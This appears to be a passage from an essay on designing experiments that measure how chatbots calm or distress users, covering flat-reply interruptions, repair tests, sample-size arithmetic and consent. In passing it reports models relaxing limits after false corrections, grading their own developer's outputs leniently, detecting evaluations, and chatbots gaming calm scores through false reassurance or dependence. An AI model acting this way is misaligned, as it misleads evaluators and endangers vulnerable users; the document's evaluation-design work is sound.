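| Turn-by-turn coding | Which chatbot people talk to | How distress at one turn predicts distress at the next | Distress grows from turn to turn |
| Repair | What the chatbot gets wrong before the user corrects it | Turns until the replies fit again | No recovery within five turns, or a relapse |
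| Graded doses | The amount of one feature | Liking, and distress that day and a week later | The amount people like best is not the one that calms them best |

### A flat stretch in the middle

The first design adapts the still-face procedure. A user has six normal turns with a chatbot, then three flat ones, then six normal ones. The flat replies are accurate and polite but short, with no questions and no acknowledgment of the user's feelings. If the woman waiting for her biopsy result wrote that she kept imagining her children without her, a flat reply might be, "Results usually arrive in the morning." A similar shift can happen in real use when a service switches models or sends a stock safety message.

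To compare several models, the researcher could use one chatbot for the first nine turns and then randomly assign each group a different model from the tenth. Everyone would have had the same interruption, so any difference in recovery would come from the last six turns. The flat replies would appear in the new model's context as if it had written them. One model might keep replying flatly, while another might return to the woman's fear for her children.

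A flat reply, like a mother's blank face, removes both warmth and contingency, so the design can't show which loss upset people. It can show how well a model helps them recover afterward.

### Replies written for someone else

In a replay test, half of the users get some replies that were written for someone else on the same topic. These borrowed replies are as warm as the real ones but aren't tailored to the user. The researcher would first calculate the matching score for the borrowed and real replies. If a judge can match the borrowed replies to their new recipients almost as often as the real ones, the chatbot's replies are too generic for the test to work, which is itself a bad result for the chatbot.

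If the matching scores differ clearly but both groups of users calm down equally, then the chatbot's adapting to what people wrote did not help them calm down. A kind text written in advance might have worked as well. The study would need enough people to rule out a meaningful difference, because a small study could easily miss one.

Researchers should ask users afterwards whether they noticed anything odd, but shouldn't simply exclude those who did. People who read closely may differ from those who don't, so excluding them from only one group would undo the random assignment. A better solution is to add a third group whose borrowed replies fit the user's feeling but not their request, because a smaller mismatch is less likely to look like a fault.

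### Whether distress grows or shrinks

An average over a conversation can hide its direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, conversations with almost the same overall score developed differently from turn to turn. To measure the direction of a user's distress, researchers could have users move a slider from 0 to 10 after every reply and then estimate

next distress = constant + r × distress now

This r is the multiplier from the toy model of two people who calm or upset each other. If r is 0.8, a user who starts 4 points above their settled level will be about 1.3 points above it after five turns. If r is 1.1, the same user will be 6.4 points above it.

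The simplest way to estimate r tends to underestimate it, because random errors in people's slider ratings make each rating a worse predictor of the next. If 30% of the variation in the ratings is random error, a true value of 1.1 will appear as about 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77, so a chatbot that steadily increased its users' distress would seem to be calming them.

A third rating solves much of this problem. Covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together across users, so

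r = covariance(now, two turns later) / covariance(now, next turn)

If the errors in different ratings are independent, they don't systematically change either covariance, so they no longer bias the estimate downward. The correction fails if some users always rate themselves too high, because the errors in their ratings are then correlated. The correction also requires many users, since dividing one uncertain number by another gives an unstable result.

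Since distress usually fades without help, the researcher also has to compare r with its value for another chatbot or for people who write alone.

### Recovering from a correction

For a repair test, the researcher writes a mistake into the conversation so that every model starts from the same point. For example, the chatbot might have mistaken the woman's fear for anger at the hospital. She then writes, "I'm not angry with them. I'm scared." Coders count the turns until the replies address her fear for three turns in a row. Other versions could include a factual error, a false memory or unwanted advice, which users often corrected in the study of the companion agent PAIR.

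It is better to report the share of conversations that have recovered by each turn than the average number of turns to recovery, which would be misleading. Suppose one model recovers immediately in six out of ten conversations and never in the other four, while another takes two turns in all ten. An average that left out the failures would favour the first model.

The evaluation should include some false corrections. For example, a user might claim that the chatbot already approved of her taking her mother's sleeping pills. A model that accepts every correction will recover fastest but give the worst advice. This risk is realistic, since reviewers at Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A model should fail if it accepts a false correction.

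A language model could code the conversations, but it shouldn't be told which model it is judging. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, graded conversations slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

Anthropic already runs a similar test, in which a model continues a real conversation from the middle and reviewers check whether it corrects course. But the original user is not there to respond. If people continued such conversations with the model and rated their distress, researchers could find out whether the correction calms them.

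### More and less of one feature

The month-long steering-vector trial already tested graded levels of relationship-seeking. Latency would be the easiest feature to vary this way, because software can delay identical replies by one, five or fifteen seconds.

Mirroring is harder to isolate because a reply that echoes more of the user's emotion may also be longer or agree with the user more. The researcher could write one plain reply and produce several versions that differ only in emotional tone, then have raters confirm that the facts, advice and length are the same. Warmth needs these checks too, since the steering vector also made its model more sycophantic.

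An evaluation needs to test at least three levels of a property such as mirroring to detect whether a middle level works best, and more to find the best level. Suppose people's liking for a chatbot rises from 5.2 to 5.9 to 6.3 out of 7 as its mirroring increases, while their distress falls by 1.4, 1.9 and 1.5 points. A company that relied on how much users liked the chatbot would choose the strongest mirroring, although the medium level calmed people more. But the 0.4-point difference in distress reduction between those two levels is small, and a study would need many people to detect it.

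### An interruption test with numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether three flat replies have a lasting effect. They recruit adults with an everyday worry, such as an exam or a dispute with a landlord, and randomly assign each person to a 15-turn chat that is either interrupted by the flat replies or uninterrupted. Participants rate their distress from 0 to 10 after each reply. The table gives invented averages.

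| Group | Turns 4–6 | Turns 7–9 | Turns 10–12 | Turns 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Interrupted | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The flat replies raise distress by 1.1 points compared with the uninterrupted group, and the difference is still 0.4 points at the end, after normal replies have returned. A researcher who looked only at the interrupted group would conclude that everyone had recovered, because their distress fell from 4.8 at the start to 4.0, but the comparison with the uninterrupted group shows that it would have fallen further without the flat replies.

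If the spread of ratings (the standard deviation) is 2 points, the final difference is d = 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, a small effect. The number of people required is roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The formula gives 392 people per group for d = 0.2, and a more exact calculation gives about 393, or 786 in total. An effect twice as large would require about a quarter as many people.

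With 393 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 0.4-point difference is about 0.28 points, so the true effect could be as small as 0.12 points, which hardly anyone would notice, or as large as 0.68.

Some participants will leave early, so the researchers would have to recruit 492 people per group to end up with 393 after losing a fifth of them. A bigger problem is that the most upset people may quit during the flat replies, which would make their group look calmer than it was. The researchers should keep asking participants for ratings after they close the chat, and count them in the group to which they were assigned.

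They can also recruit fewer people by adjusting distress at the end of the chat for each person's distress beforehand. If the two measures correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the unexplained variation, and about 252 people per group are enough.

Testing each person in both conditions on different days reduces the total to about 199 people, assuming a person's two scores correlate at 0.5. The total would be 120 at a correlation of 0.7 and 316 at 0.2. This approach suits latency better than interruption, because someone who gets flat replies one day may distrust the chatbot the next. Researchers can randomise the order and check whether it affects the results, but people will still remember the first chat.

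Comparing how strongly two chatbots' users react to an interruption would take many more participants. With an interrupted and an uninterrupted group for each chatbot, detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects would take about 785 people in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in total. Giving everyone the same first nine turns and changing only the model that follows would reduce this to about 393 people per model, because the uninterrupted groups would be unnecessary. A company could afford this for a major release, though probably not for every small update.

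### What a simulated user can replace

Many laboratories would prefer to run these tests with a language model as the user, because this is faster and avoids upsetting real people. But a simulated user produces text with no known distress behind it for researchers to measure. If it writes "I feel calmer now", this may only be a likely continuation of the conversation.

The objection rules out using simulated users to measure relief, but many useful scores measure only the chatbot's behavior. Researchers don't need real users to find out whether a model's replies fit the messages, how many turns the model takes to accept a correction, or whether its tone becomes more alarmed as the user's does. Simulated users are also the only acceptable choice for some dangerous tests, such as testing how an unfinished model responds to a user who says he has taken an overdose.

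Evaluators could sensibly start by testing ten models on simulated users, then discard those that fail and test the best few with people. If simulations repeatedly rank models in the same order as tests of people's recovery do, laboratories can rely on simulations more. Until then, laboratories should be as cautious as Anthropic was in the same system card, where it called the result of a harmful manipulation test inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets instead of people.

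### Words, bodies and guesses about the purpose

Another limitation is that a program that scores the emotion in people's words does not measure what happens in their bodies. The problem is worst for arousal, which text barely reveals. Quan and colleagues also found that people typed about 4% fewer characters per turn with each day they used PAIR, while their ratings of its helpfulness rose. Some had learned to be brief, but at least one had begun to withdraw. A program might score both kinds of short message as calm.

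Physiological measures wouldn't resolve the objection either, because heart rate also changes with speech and attention. The best reply to it is to use each method for what it can measure. Text scores are suitable for measuring the chatbot's tone, since a typed reply gives the user only text. Users' own ratings of valence and arousal should be the main measure of their feelings, and wearable sensors could record heart rate in a smaller group. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever one shows an effect.

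People may also guess what the study is testing and give the answers they think the researchers want. If someone realises that the flat replies are supposed to upset her, she might report more distress than she feels. Researchers can describe the study as one about conversations with different chatbots, and ask everyone at the end what they think it was testing. They can also hide a chatbot's estimates of people's feelings, as Quan and colleagues did. A behavioural measure, such as how soon people can concentrate on a task after the chat, would be harder to fake.

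Models can detect tests too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being evaluated. If a chatbot behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, its score will be too high. Including people with real worries would also help here, because their conversations would be more natural than scripted ones. The researchers should still leave odd instructions and rating questions out of the text the model sees.

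### Consent, limits and debriefing

An interruption test deliberately makes some people feel worse. Running one on ordinary customers without telling them would be wrong, even if the company's terms of service allowed experiments. But companies already change models and send flat replies without measuring the effects, so refusing to run careful tests doesn't protect users from the same experience.

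The strongest argument for these experiments is that they don't have to create new distress. Researchers can recruit people who already have a moderate worry, limit the flat replies to three turns, and make sure everyone gets a proper conversation afterwards. The consent form can explain that some replies may fit poorly without revealing when. The form should also state that people can stop at any time and still be paid.

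The software needs an automatic limit. For example, it could restore normal replies if distress rises by three points or reaches 9, and alert a trained person if a message suggests danger. Participants who trigger either step should stay in their original group for the analysis, since removing them would hide the worst effects. In the debriefing, researchers should explain which replies were flat or borrowed, because someone who had confided a secret might otherwise think she had said something wrong. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data.

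Replay tests also raise a privacy problem, because a reply written for one person can reveal something about them to another. The people whose conversations supply the replies must give consent too, and the researchers have to remove names and recognisable details. They should also check that each borrowed reply suits the message it will answer, because a cheerful reply to someone who has just hinted at suicide would be dangerous.

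These precautions make the results less general. Quan and colleagues, for instance, tested PAIR with university approval and recruited only people who were not in psychological or psychiatric treatment. A chatbot that calms these people could still fail to calm someone with severe depression. Researchers could later extend the tests to patients, with clinicians present. They should start with the repair and latency tests, because deliberately flat replies are harder to justify for people who are already very ill.

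### Soothing people who ought to be worried

The most serious objection to these tests is that a company could train its chatbot to score higher on calming people, and the easiest way to do that might be to tell them that everything will be fine. But a man who writes that his chest hurts and his left arm feels heavy should be worried enough to call an ambulance.

Tests should therefore include justified worries. Since researchers can't recruit people who are having heart attacks, participants would have to imagine the situation, talk to the chatbot and decide what to do. The table gives invented results for two chatbots.

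| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in distress, harmless worry | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fall in distress, real danger | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Would call for help in real danger | 55% | 92% |

Averaged over both situations, distress falls by 2.0 points with Chatbot A and by about 1.1 with Chatbot B, so a score based only on distress reduction would favor Chatbot A, even though it is more dangerous. The solution is to require a minimum rate of good decisions, however much a chatbot calms users. If the minimum were 90%, Chatbot A would fail.

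This solution works well when experts agree on what the person should do. It is harder to apply to a quarrel between sisters, where one, both or neither may have good reason to feel guilty. Researchers could check whether the chatbot tells each sister that she was right, and follow people for a week to see whether any relief lasts.

A chatbot could also score well by making people dependent on it, because users who can't settle without it may feel great relief when it answers. To detect this, some later ratings should cover a bad evening when the user has agreed not to open the app. The company should also keep part of the test out of training and use situations there that the developers haven't seen. If the training score keeps improving but the score on that part doesn't, the model has probably learned to pass the test without getting better at helping people.
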